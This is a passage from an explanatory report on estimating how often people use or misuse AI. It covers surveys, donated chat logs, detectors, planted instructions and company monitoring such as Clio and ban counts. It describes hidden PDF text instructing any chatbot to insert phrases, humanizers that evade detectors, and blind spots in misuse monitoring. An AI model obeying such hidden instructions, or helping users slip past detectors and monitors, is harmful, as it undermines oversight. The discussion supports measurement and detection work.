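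The survey questions probably missed many people who had used AI at least once, but the comparison doesn't show that those people lied. Researchers could test this better by asking the donors themselves, limiting the question to the past month instead of their whole time on Prolific, and specifying exactly what counts as help.

### Logs from exams that allowed AI

Exam software can record behavior without relying on volunteers to donate data. In *When Chatting Isn't Cheating*, Joyner, Beda and colleagues (2024) studied two online graduate computer science courses at Georgia Tech. Students could use any website during the multiple-choice exams but could not consult other people or use a second device. The software filmed each student, recorded the screen and listed the web addresses the student opened. The researchers counted a student as an AI user if the list included any of 13 AI sites.

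The rate ranged from 6.4% on one exam in summer 2023 to 33.9% on another that fall. In the summer, it was about 7% in one course and about 20% in the other. On the first course's second exam, the rate rose from 7.2% in summer to 33.9% in fall, although the questions hadn't changed. The researchers could see no clear cause. An accurate figure for one course in one term can therefore be badly wrong for the next term.

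People sometimes open an AI site without using its AI. Joyner and colleagues watched recordings of 20 flagged sessions and found no AI use in six. Three students had visited Semantic Scholar, a research-paper search engine with some AI features, just to fetch an assigned reading. The other three had left ChatGPT open in the background.

For the exam with the 7.2% rate, they tried to review all 15 flagged sessions, and only one recording was unusable. This makes it possible to see how the rate depends on the definition:

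| What counts as AI use | Sessions | Share of about 208 students |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an AI site | 15 | 7.2% |
| Asked the AI at least one question, or gave it material to work on | 11 of the 14 with a usable recording | 5.3% |
| Used the AI throughout the exam | 6 of the 14 with a usable recording | 2.9% |

One of the 11 students typed a single question into ChatGPT and never went back to read the reply. At the other extreme, three students entered the exam questions and submitted ChatGPT's answers unchanged. A survey question about "using AI in an exam" would count all of these students the same way.

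The logs show that in 2023, most students on a technical course didn't use AI in an exam even though they were allowed to. They don't show how honest students are about AI use, because nobody asked these students about it and they had nothing to hide. A ban would have made the records less complete, because students who wanted to break it would have had good reason to use a phone, and the records only list sites opened on the exam computer.

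### What consent rules out

Data donation depends on people agreeing to hand over evidence about themselves. That asks much more of people who used a chatbot to plan a fraud or write malicious code than of people who, at worst, used one to answer a $2 survey. Pickering, in *Ethical Approaches to Studying Cybercrime*, observes that a criminal is unlikely to consent to research.

Even people who agree to donate their chats can leave things out, and good practice encourages this. Zhao and colleagues recommend letting donors choose which kinds of data and which periods to share, and the companion-chatbot study let people remove sensitive passages before uploading their chats. In a project described in Gómez Ortega's *Sensitive data donation in practice* (2025), 18 of the 35 people who donated records from a menstrual-tracking app gave only part of their data. Someone who has committed a crime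 could delete the relevant conversations or donate the history of a different account.

Researchers can't promise complete secrecy to people who donate their chats. In the United States, if researchers have a certificate of confidentiality, they can refuse to identify participants during criminal and other legal proceedings, according to *Privacy Protection*, a page from the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS). But the sample consent form in the University of Arizona's *Certificates of Confidentiality* (2021) warns participants that a certificate does not prevent legally required reporting. In Germany, researchers who learn of a crime are often unsure whether they must keep it secret or disclose it, according to KonsortSWD's *Researchers between the obligation of confidentiality and the duty of disclosure* (2023). An honest consent form has to explain these limits,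 and people who have misused AI, whom researchers most want to study, have the most reason to take the warning seriously.

The Prolific study partly avoided this problem by disclosing little about its purpose. Its consent form stated that the researchers might "use a coded identifier to connect your responses to prior research records", but didn't mention the chat histories. An ethics board approved this for a study of paid surveys. Such limited disclosure would be much harder to justify if participants might unknowingly hand over evidence that could send them to prison. Chats can also contain private information about other people. If someone asked a chatbot for help making sexual images of a classmate, the classmate would not have agreed to let researchers read about it.

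Serious misuse is probably also too rare for donation studies of the current size to measure. Suppose researchers searched 1,252 complete histories from randomly chosen users, as many as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, and found no case of a particular crime. The 95% upper limit for its prevalence would be about 3/1,252, or 0.24%, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of finding nothing. Among a billion users, 0.24% is 2.4 million people. If those who commit the crime never donate their histories, researchers would find no cases however common the crime was.

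## Estimates from the work itself: detectors, planted instructions and supervised exams

Looking for signs of AI in submitted work covers students who lie in surveys, ignore them or would never donate their chat histories, because they still have to hand in their essays.

### From flagged texts to a prevalence

Jabarian and Imas (2025) explain in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that anyone who uses a detector has to consider two kinds of error. The detector flags some human-written texts as AI-written, and it misses some AI-written ones. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags, and the detection rate is the share of AI-written texts it catches.

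Let *q* be the share of texts that are AI-written, *d* the detection rate and *e* the false-positive rate. The flagged share *f* is made up of correct and mistaken flags:

*f* = *qd* + (1 − *q*)*e*

Solving for *q* gives the corrected estimate:

*q* = (*f* − *e*) / (*d* − *e*)

Suppose a university runs a detector on the essays from courses that ban AI. It flags 12% of them, and its false-positive rate is 2%. The estimate then depends on the detection rate:

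| Detection rate | Share of essays that are AI-written |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 40% | 26% |
| 20% | 56% |

With 1,000 essays, the standard error is only 1.3 points at a detection rate of 80%, so checking more essays would barely narrow this range. The top row still gives a lower bound. A detector can catch at most 100% of the AI-written essays, so at least 10% of all the essays must be AI-written if the false-positive rate is right.

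Researchers can measure a detector's false-positive rate fairly well, because they have plenty of text from before ChatGPT. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on manuscripts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. It flagged 40 of the 18,467 abstracts submitted from January 2021 to September 2022, or 0.22%. In 2024 it flagged 23%. False positives can account for hardly any of that, so the true share of abstracts with AI-generated text was about 23% if the detector caught all of them and 38% if it caught only 60%.

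The detection rate is harder to measure. Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors on texts whose origin they knew. One of them, Pangram, rarely mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human text, and it remained mostly accurate when they used a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to evade detection. The other detectors were less consistent. These results are much better than those of early detectors, but they apply to the texts and disguises that the researchers chose. A student might rewrite every second sentence by hand, or take only the argument and the structure from a chatbot. To measure the detection rate for such students, researchers would need a sample of their essays, but nobody can identify the students who disguise their work best.

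Authors who admit using AI are an imperfect substitute for those who hide it. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of the articles in the journal JAMA Network Open in March 2025, compared with monthly rates of 0% to 2.2% before chatbots became popular. It flagged only 40% of the articles whose authors disclosed AI use. If 40% were the detection rate for everyone, between 24% and 28% of the articles would contain AI text. But few authors disclosed any use, and some who did may have used AI for less than 10% of the text, which is the detector's threshold. Authors who hide their use could be easier to catch because they used AI more heavily, or harder because they disguised the AI text.

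Disguise can also make measured AI use fall while actual use rises. Suppose the share of AI-written essays rises from 20% to 30%, but the detection rate falls from 80% to 50% because students learn to edit what they paste. If the false-positive rate stays at 2%, the share of essays flagged falls from 17.6% to 16.4%. A university that tracked only the flags would report a small decline in a year when AI use had grown by half. An AI company that counts harmful conversations with a classifier has the same problem.

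### Estimating a whole collection at once

Researchers can estimate the share of texts that are AI-written without deciding whether any particular text is. Suppose the word "meticulous" appears in 2% of human-written reviews and 30% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 4.8% of this year's reviews, applying the detector correction with that word as the detector gives an AI-written share of (0.048 − 0.02) / (0.30 − 0.02), or 10%.

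Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, extended the idea to all the non-technical adjectives in reviews of papers submitted to AI conferences. They took reviews from before ChatGPT as examples of human writing, then gave a language model the conferences' reviewing instructions and had it review papers too. From these two sets they estimated how likely a human and an AI were to produce each sentence's combination of adjectives. They treated the new reviews as a mixture of the two kinds of writing and looked for the AI share, α, that made the observed sentences most probable. In symbols, they maximized

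Σᵢ log[(1 − α)*P*(*x*ᵢ) + α*Q*(*x*ᵢ)]

where *P*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability of sentence *i* in human writing and *Q*(*x*ᵢ) its probability in AI writing. A sentence that is much likelier in AI writing pulls α up, and one that is likelier in human writing pulls it down. To check the method, they mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions and confirmed that it recovered them.

"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline. The paper found no significant evidence of AI use in reviews for the Nature family of journals. These estimates are shares of sentences, so they don't show whether a few reviewers pasted in whole AI-written reviews or many had AI rewrite a paragraph.

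The weak point is *Q*, which depends on how the researchers prompted the model, so this method has the same problem as an unknown detection rate. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, later applied the mixture approach to 1.1 million papers. Liang's group had put LLM use in computer science abstracts from early 2024 at 18%, while another group using the same kind of method on the same source got 35%. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, cite this gap as an example of how much the choice of prompts and models matters.

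Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, avoided the problem by not generating any AI text. They looked for words that had suddenly become more common in abstracts and treated the excess as a sign of AI. The newer paper by Holzwarth and colleagues shows how this works with the word "these". From its trend in 2018 to 2022, they expected it to appear in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. The excess is 17 points. Some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained the word anyway, though, so the share of AI-assisted abstracts must be larger than the excess. Even if every one of them contained "these", it would have to be at least

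(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 25%

This is the top row of the detector table in another form, with the detection rate set to 100%. Holzwarth and colleagues counted the papers that contained at least one word from a long list of such markers. If the list is long enough, almost every AI-assisted paper contains a marker, so the minimum should be close to the real share.

Holzwarth and colleagues applied this method to 1.2 million open-access papers and estimated that 89% of those from December 2025 showed signs of AI, as did 68% of abstracts. In passages of equal length, the figure was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. A paper counts if AI helped with any part of it, which is one reason the figure for whole papers is so high. For 2024, they estimate 31% for abstracts and 52% for full papers, whereas earlier studies that used only the raw excess had put the share at 12%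 to 16%.

The 89% estimate depends heavily on what people would have written without AI. In 2022, 83% of full papers contained at least one word from a fixed list of marker words, and in 2025, 95% did. On the pre-ChatGPT trend, the 2025 figure would have been about 84%, which gives an estimate of 68% for that list. If people had picked up the same words on their own, raising the figure without AI to 90%, the estimate would fall to 50%. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, found that words such as "delve" and "meticulous" have become more common in speech, so some of this is happening. Other authors now avoid those words because they look like AI, which has the opposite effect on the estimate. When Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method in a simulation, it recovered the true share to within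 two percentage points, but the simulation assumed that human vocabulary stayed the same.

*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites the broader objection that vocabulary changes are not a calibrated measure of AI use. Surveys offer some support for the estimates. Holzwarth and colleagues note that more than 70% of respondents to a publisher's survey in mid-2025 used AI for writing assistance. It seems safe to say that most biomedical papers now involve some AI, but not that the share is 89% rather than 75%.

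### AI text and broken rules

None of these figures is a rate of misuse. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Chavda (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center ran a detector on 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. Most website owners are free to write their pages however they like, including with AI. Whether an AI-written text breaks a rule depends on who wrote it and for whom, and a detector can't identify either from the wording.

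Scientific journals rarely forbid AI. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, checked the policies of 5,114 journals and found that 27 banned its use, while 3,556 allowed it but required authors to disclose it. Authors who break the rules therefore usually do so by not disclosing their use. He and Bu searched 75,172 full papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed AI use. They estimate that in the first quarter of 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

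That ratio probably overstates concealment. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments, but some journals collect them in a cover letter or an online form that readers never see. Their method also can't separate drafting from polishing, and an author who had a chatbot fix the grammar may not have thought it worth declaring. At the cancer journals, which ask for disclosure on submission, fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use, according to infoDOCKET's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (2025). Most use there still went undisclosed, but the disclosure rate was far higher than one in 40.

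The same journals banned reviewers from using AI in late 2023, so flagged reviewer comments give something closer to a misuse rate. In 2024, Evanko and Di Natale's detector flagged 4.8% of these comments, compared with 0.03% of those from before ChatGPT. The number of flagged comments fell from 46 to 34 in the quarter after the ban, then began to climb again. Because the ban was simple and applied to every reviewer, 4.8% is a reasonable minimum for the share of comments that broke it. The same detector's 23% figure for abstracts can't be read as a minimum rate of rule-breaking.

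### The dispute over survey workers

Estimates of AI use on research websites also vary widely. Sehgal and colleagues matched chat histories to Prolific submissions and found a rate of 1%, but other methods have given much higher rates.

Short survey answers give a text detector little text to analyze, so many researchers record behavior instead. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) flagged people who pasted text or who pressed far fewer keys than their answers had characters. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question. They also counted anyone who admitted using AI. On Prolific, they counted 4 of 50 people in a five-minute survey, 1 of 50 in a longer one, and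 none of the 50 whom they had asked not to use AI. On Mechanical Turk, they counted 41 of 49.

With only 50 people, 4 flags are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Nobody knew which answers came from a chatbot, and two people who read the answers disagreed with the flags in 17 cases. They thought 11 flagged participants were genuine and suspected 6 who hadn't been flagged. But the gap between the two websites is too wide to be explained by chance. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) is a firsthand report from a lab where up to 45% of submissions had evidently involved AI. One answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do." The paper also reports that classifiers, behavior and self-reports gave different rates.

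The public argument has been mostly about AI agents, programs that complete a whole survey without a human. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argued that these agents could threaten the existence of online survey research. He and a colleague later argued that the contamination of surveys was already substantial. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues question the evidence for this in *Reply to Westwood* (2026). The journal that had published Westwood's work rejected their letter, so they posted it themselves. They disclose that one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

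*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven websites failed tests designed to catch AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. If people on the websites also fail 2.4% of the time, at least about 4% of participants on the best website and 40% on the worst were AI agents. But people answering at home may be more distracted than people being watched in a lab, and so fail more often. If 6% of them fail, the best website might have no agents at all, though human error is a less plausible explanation for the 41% on the worst.

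Andrew Gordon, the Prolific employee from the letter, led a study that found few agents. He told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that Prolific's checker had caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. When a study finds few agents, the main concern is that the checker missed some, not that it flagged humans. The test covered only five agents, one of which Prolific had built, and an agent designed to get past the checker may be harder to catch.

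Prolific also has a check for people who use AI to answer open questions. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports a false-positive rate of 0.6% and a precision of 98.7%, meaning that 98.7% of the check's flags were correct. Precision depends on how common AI answers are, and both figures can be true only if at least 31% of the answers in the test involved AI. If the true share on the website is 1%, as the chat histories suggest, more than a third of the flags would be wrong, even if the check caught every case.

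The two camps partly measure different things, since a worker who asks ChatGPT about one question is not an agent. For ordinary help on Prolific, the donated chat histories are probably closer to the truth than the highest published rates, because they cover all kinds of studies. They can't show how common agents are, because someone running a hundred fake accounts would not have donated their chat histories.

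### Planted instructions

A planted instruction is text hidden in a document that tells a chatbot to do something recognizable. A teacher might add a line in tiny white letters to an essay question, asking for a mention of a particular Finnish composer. A student won't notice the line when reading the question, but if they paste the question into a chatbot, they may hand in an essay with an unexpected paragraph on the composer.

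The largest published use of the method took place in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. One of its two policies for reviewers banned AI, and the other allowed it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they were happy with either policy. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers attached to those papers had broken the ban.

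In total they caught 795 reviews by 506 people. Of these reviewers, 51 had used AI in more than half of their reviews, and the organizers removed them from the pool.

To catch them, the organizers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any chatbot to include both in its review. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of drawing any given pair at less than one in ten billion. Even a review that happened to contain 100 phrases from the list, which make about 5,000 pairs, would match its paper's pair by accident only about once in three million times. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely spotted the hidden text and mentioned it. The organizers did not use ordinary AI detectors, and they took no action against reviewers who were allowed to use AI.

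The 795 cases are unusually strong evidence of misuse because the reviewers had explicitly agreed to the rule and are unlikely to have misunderstood it. ICML's *LLM Policy* had also warned that breaking the rule could get their own papers rejected.

The true number must be higher than 795, because the trick caught only reviewers who gave the PDF to a chatbot and kept both phrases in the text they submitted. Reviewers who rewrote the chatbot's review, or pasted in their own notes instead of the paper, would have escaped detection. Chatbots also sometimes failed to follow the instruction, although most followed it in more than 80% of the organizers' trials. Dividing 795 by 0.8 to correct for these failures gives about 990 reviews, but that still omits reviewers who evaded the trick. The hidden text was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and nobody knows how many reviewers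 took precautions.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the 795 reviews as about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. If half of all reviews came under the ban, the rate among them was about 2%, and if a quarter did, it was about 4%. The reviewers under the ban had volunteered for it or accepted it without complaint, so a ban imposed on everyone would probably be broken more often.

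Pangram's developers estimated that AI had fully generated about 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference, according to a *Nature* headline reproduced in Ben's Bites' *Pangram Labs*. But ICLR let reviewers use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so an AI-written review didn't necessarily break the rules. The 21% covers both permitted and forbidden use, while ICML's 1% covers only forbidden use that reviewers made no effort to hide. The two figures would differ a great deal even if reviewers at both conferences behaved identically.

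Planted instructions carry more risk in a classroom or a survey. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* warns researchers that white text can become visible to people who use dark mode or assistive technology. A blind student whose software reads the page aloud would hear the line about the Finnish composer and might write about him. Using a random pair of phrases doesn't solve this, because it guards against chance matches and the student would be following the instruction. Somebody would have to ask the student before counting the case as misuse.

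### Unsupervised work and supervised exams

A university can compare how well the same students do with and without supervision, instead of examining the text. Students who do very well at home but badly in the exam hall may have had help at home.

In 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, became well known for comparing his students' scores on a take-home midterm and an in-person final. After a gunman killed two students on campus, some students were anxious about sitting exams in a crowded room, so Serrano let his class take the midterm at home. The average score was 96 out of 100, and 40 students got full marks. He then held the final in person, and the average fell to 48. According to The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’*, he believes at least 50 students cheated on the midterm.

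The drop alone is weaker evidence than it looks. The course average is usually between 65 and 80, so the midterm average was 16 to 31 points above normal and the final average was 17 to 32 points below. Cheating on the midterm can't directly explain why students did so much worse than usual on the final. The final may have been harder. The students were also different. The course had never had more than 30 students, but this time 86 enrolled, and the promise of take-home exams probably attracted weaker ones. Some may have learned less because they expected to take the final at home, and others may have been frightened in the exam room. The midterm was harder than in earlier years, which makes the average of 96 more suspicious, but students had unlimited time for it.

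The students who left provide stronger evidence. Eighteen dropped the course after Serrano's announcement, and nine more skipped the final. Of these 27 students, 22 had full marks on the midterm. If all 86 took the midterm, then 22 of the 40 students with full marks left (55%), compared with 5 of the other 46 (11%). Honest students with perfect scores had little reason to avoid a second exam. Serrano and his graders also found that ChatGPT's answers were similar to students' convoluted ones. Together, these findings make widespread cheating very likely, but they don't establish how many students cheated. Some of the 22 may have left because they were anxious or had been relying on notes.

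A much larger study followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* that after students took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished the work in 30% less time. Within six months, their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%. The researchers, from Stockholm University and the University of Hong Kong, linked the drop to students who "outsourced" their homework, whom they identified by accurate answers completed quickly.

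This gap can reflect both higher homework scores, because a chatbot does the work, and lower exam scores, because the student no longer learns from doing it. A student who had a chatbot do all their homework last year but none this month might still do badly in this month's exam. Some students may also have turned to AI because they were already struggling or losing interest, and their exam scores might have fallen anyway. A chatbot that explains a problem well can also lead to quick, correct homework without any cheating. The study is better evidence about what AI does to learning than about how many students broke a rule, especially as teachers may have allowed some of the use.

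To separate the effect of AI from the ordinary difference between homework and exam results, researchers need to know how large that difference was before ChatGPT. Igor Chirikov, one of the researchers behind the large American survey of AI cheating, made a before-and-after comparison of grades. He used public records of the marks that a large research university in Texas gave more than 500,000 students between 2018 and 2025, and used course syllabuses to identify the courses that relied on writing and coding that a chatbot could do. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees* (2026) reports that the share of A grades in these courses rose by 13 percentage points from its 2022 level, an increase of 30%. Grades did not rise as much where students took exams in person.

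A general softening of standards would have raised grades in both groups of courses, so the comparison accounts for the most obvious alternative explanation. It can't rule out changes that affected only the exposed courses. Their teachers may have started to allow AI and rewarded the better work that resulted, or may have changed the assignments. Stronger students may also have moved into these courses, or weaker ones out of them. Chirikov cautioned that grades reflect ability, effort, standards and course difficulty, and that a rise "does not automatically mean something is wrong".

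Even if AI caused the whole increase, it would still be unclear how many students used it. The figures imply that about 43% of grades in the exposed courses were As in 2022, and 57% were lower. If using AI always raised a lower grade to an A, students would have needed it for 23% of those lower grades to produce the extra 13 points. If it worked only one time in three, they would have needed it for 68%. Students who would have earned an A anyway don't add to the increase, however much they used AI.

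## What these methods could add to misuse monitoring

Universities usually see only the finished work. AI companies hold the conversations behind it, including those of people who would never answer a survey. These companies publish a good deal about the misuse they detect, but little that helps estimate how much goes undetected.

### What AI companies publish

The biggest published numbers are for banned accounts. Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the six months before:

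| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Anthropic doesn't give the total number of accounts alongside these counts, so the counts don't show what share of accounts broke the rules. The trend is also hard to interpret. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for late 2024, and the number fell by more than a third before it rose. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) said the bans were for breaches of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) was also listing breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions, so the count could include people who only broke the rules by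 using Claude from a country Anthropic doesn't support. The longer list may explain part of the rise in late 2025, but bans then rose eightfold with no further change in the wording.

Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026 there were 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and about 11% of appeals succeeded. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, 42,000 bans were mistakes. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, about 1.2 million were. The true number is probably in between, because wrongly banned users have more reason to appeal than other banned users, but some wrongly banned users will open another account instead.

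One person or group can also use many accounts, so the number of misuse cases depends on whether we count accounts or campaigns. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign to distill ChatGPT, which means training another model on its answers to copy its abilities, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

Both companies also count their reports of child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports, while OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597. ChatGPT has far more users, so the gap doesn't show that its users are more likely to offend. A year earlier, Anthropic looked only for matches with known images and reported 613 pieces of content. It has since added a classifier that can recognize new images, but only 2,018 of the 15,079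 reports came from it, so most of the increase must have another cause.

Companies describe the most serious misuse in case studies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and attempts at biological misuse. Anthropic notes that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. OpenAI publishes similar studies, such as *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), which describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, October 2026) reports on two newer cases.

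Google has a broader view because it owns Mandiant, which investigates computer break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's investigations and on activity in Google's chatbot, Gemini. Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* lists a later edition that also covers misuse of other companies' tools. These reports show what attackers do with AI, but not how many attackers there are.

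Percentages in such reports can be mistaken for prevalence. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3% of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity had used AI to write malware. This is a share of the accounts Anthropic caught. Suppose only half of all attackers who use Claude write malware with it, but Anthropic is twice as likely to catch those attackers as the rest. Malware writers would then make up two-thirds of the banned accounts, close to the published figure.

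The nearest thing to a rate of misuse comes from the documents that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports the company's estimate that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Because this is a share of revenue, the share of customers who broke the rules depends on how much they spent. If they spent 20 times as much as other customers on average, 6% of revenue would come from about 0.3% of customers. If they spent half as much, it would come from about 11%. The estimate also excludes people with free accounts.

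The estimate also covers only violations that Anthropic found, and the company warned that the figure may change as monitoring improves. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), the estimate includes breaches of commercial terms as well as usage policies, so some of the violations may have harmed only Anthropic.

### Random samples and summaries of conversations

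Social media companies have a better measure. Facebook and YouTube publish how many posts and videos they remove, but they also take a random sample of views and have reviewers check what people saw. They estimate prevalence as the share of sampled views that went to forbidden material. When Facebook first published this figure for hate speech, in 2020, it was 10 or 11 in every 10,000 views. Because the sample includes posts that no user or program flagged, the company can tell whether a rise in removals comes from more hate speech or from better detection.

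An AI company could sample conversations in the same way, though it would need to decide what to count. A request for malware that the chatbot refuses is an attempt at misuse, while one that it fulfills may lead to an attack. If the chatbot gets better at refusing, the share of conversations with harmful answers will fall even if just as many people ask.

Unlike social media posts, which are often public, conversations with chatbots can include details of people's illnesses and their employers' secrets. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a system that Anthropic built to study conversations without having people read them. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each cluster. Before an analyst sees the results, Clio discards clusters with too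 few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any that still contain private information.

Clio has already helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. No single conversation would have revealed the network. Anthropic has since used Clio in investigations together with hierarchical summarization, which summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes those summaries.

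Clio can also measure how common ordinary uses are. In a sample of a million conversations, more than 10% were about developing websites and mobile apps. The sample came from individual users and left out business customers and programs that connect to Claude directly, which are important channels for professional misuse.

Rare misuse is harder to measure because Clio's privacy rule can remove small clusters. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's results, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a cluster too small to keep. With that minimum, if 40 of a million conversations were about making a certain weapon, Clio would either drop them or put them in a broader cluster, perhaps one on chemistry. It could also drop 200 such conversations from a single user, because a cluster also needs enough different accounts. This is a serious gap if a few heavy users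 are responsible for most misuse, as they were among the Prolific workers.

Small classification errors also distort estimates more for rare categories. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations, and it put 94% of them in the right category. Random guessing would have been right 5% of the time, which suggests there were about 20 categories. If Clio also misclassified 6% of real conversations, and these errors were spread evenly over the wrong categories, a category that contained 0.1% of conversations would appear to contain about 0.4%.

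### How many people a survey would need

Surveys have the same difficulty with rare behavior, and protecting respondents makes it much worse. Suppose one person in 1,000 has used AI for a certain harmful purpose in the past year, and researchers want a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. The variance formulas for each method give the following sample sizes:

| Method | People needed |
|---|---|
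| Direct question, everyone honest | 4,000 |
| Randomized response with Warner's spinner (*p* = 0.75) | 3 million |
| List experiment, counts with a standard deviation of 1 | 16 million |

The spinner method would need about as many people as there are students in the UK, and the list method would need more than five times as many. Even with that many people, the 95% interval would run from about zero to 0.2%.

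Only about four of the 4,000 direct answers would come from people who had done it, so the estimate would double if four others mistakenly answered yes. Tracking changes takes still larger samples. Researchers would need about 23,500 honest answers each year to have an 80% chance of noticing that the rate had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%.

### Reading a random sample alongside the flags

A company can review far more conversations than a researcher can survey people. If reviewers read 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and found 10 harmful ones, the estimated rate would be 0.01%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.005% to 0.018%. At a minute per conversation, the reading would take one person about a year.

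Software could do it much faster. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running Clio on 100,000 conversations at $48.81. But if a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, it will add about 100 false flags to the 10 real cases. The usual correction for detector error doesn't help when real cases are this rare, because it requires knowing the false-positive rate almost exactly. With 110 flags, a company would conclude that there were 20 harmful conversations if it believed the rate was 0.09%, and none if it believed the rate was 0.11%.

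People therefore need to check the flagged conversations and a random sample of the unflagged ones. For example, a classifier might flag 20,000 of a service's 10 million conversations. If reviewers read a random 2,000 of those and find 400 harmful, that suggests 4,000 harmful conversations among all those flagged. If they also read a random 20,000 of the unflagged conversations and find two harmful, that suggests about 1,000 among the almost 10 million unflagged. The estimated total is 5,000 harmful conversations, or 0.05% of all conversations.

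The two missed cases are also the best evidence of how well the classifier works. It seems to catch 4,000 of 5,000 harmful conversations, or 80%. But with only two missed cases to go on, the true number of missed conversations could be anywhere from about 120 to 3,600, which would put the detection rate between 53% and 97%. The combined estimate, with an interval of about 4,100 to 7,600 harmful conversations across the whole service, is still more precise than reading 22,000 conversations at random. A random sample of that size would find about 11 harmful conversations and give an interval of 2,500 to 9,000.

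Reviewers also make mistakes. If they misjudged one harmless conversation in 1,000, they would wrongly label 20 of the 20,000 unflagged conversations harmful and find only two real cases. A second person should therefore check every conversation that the first reviewer calls harmful.

Random review would intrude on users' privacy, since reviewers would read thousands of strangers' conversations to find a handful of harmful ones. Removing names first would help. Social media companies have used random review for years, but publishing an estimate of AI misuse based on it is still a proposal. A company that already reviews flagged conversations would mostly need to add the random sample and publish the result with its uncertainty interval.

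### Surveys and logs that users agree to share

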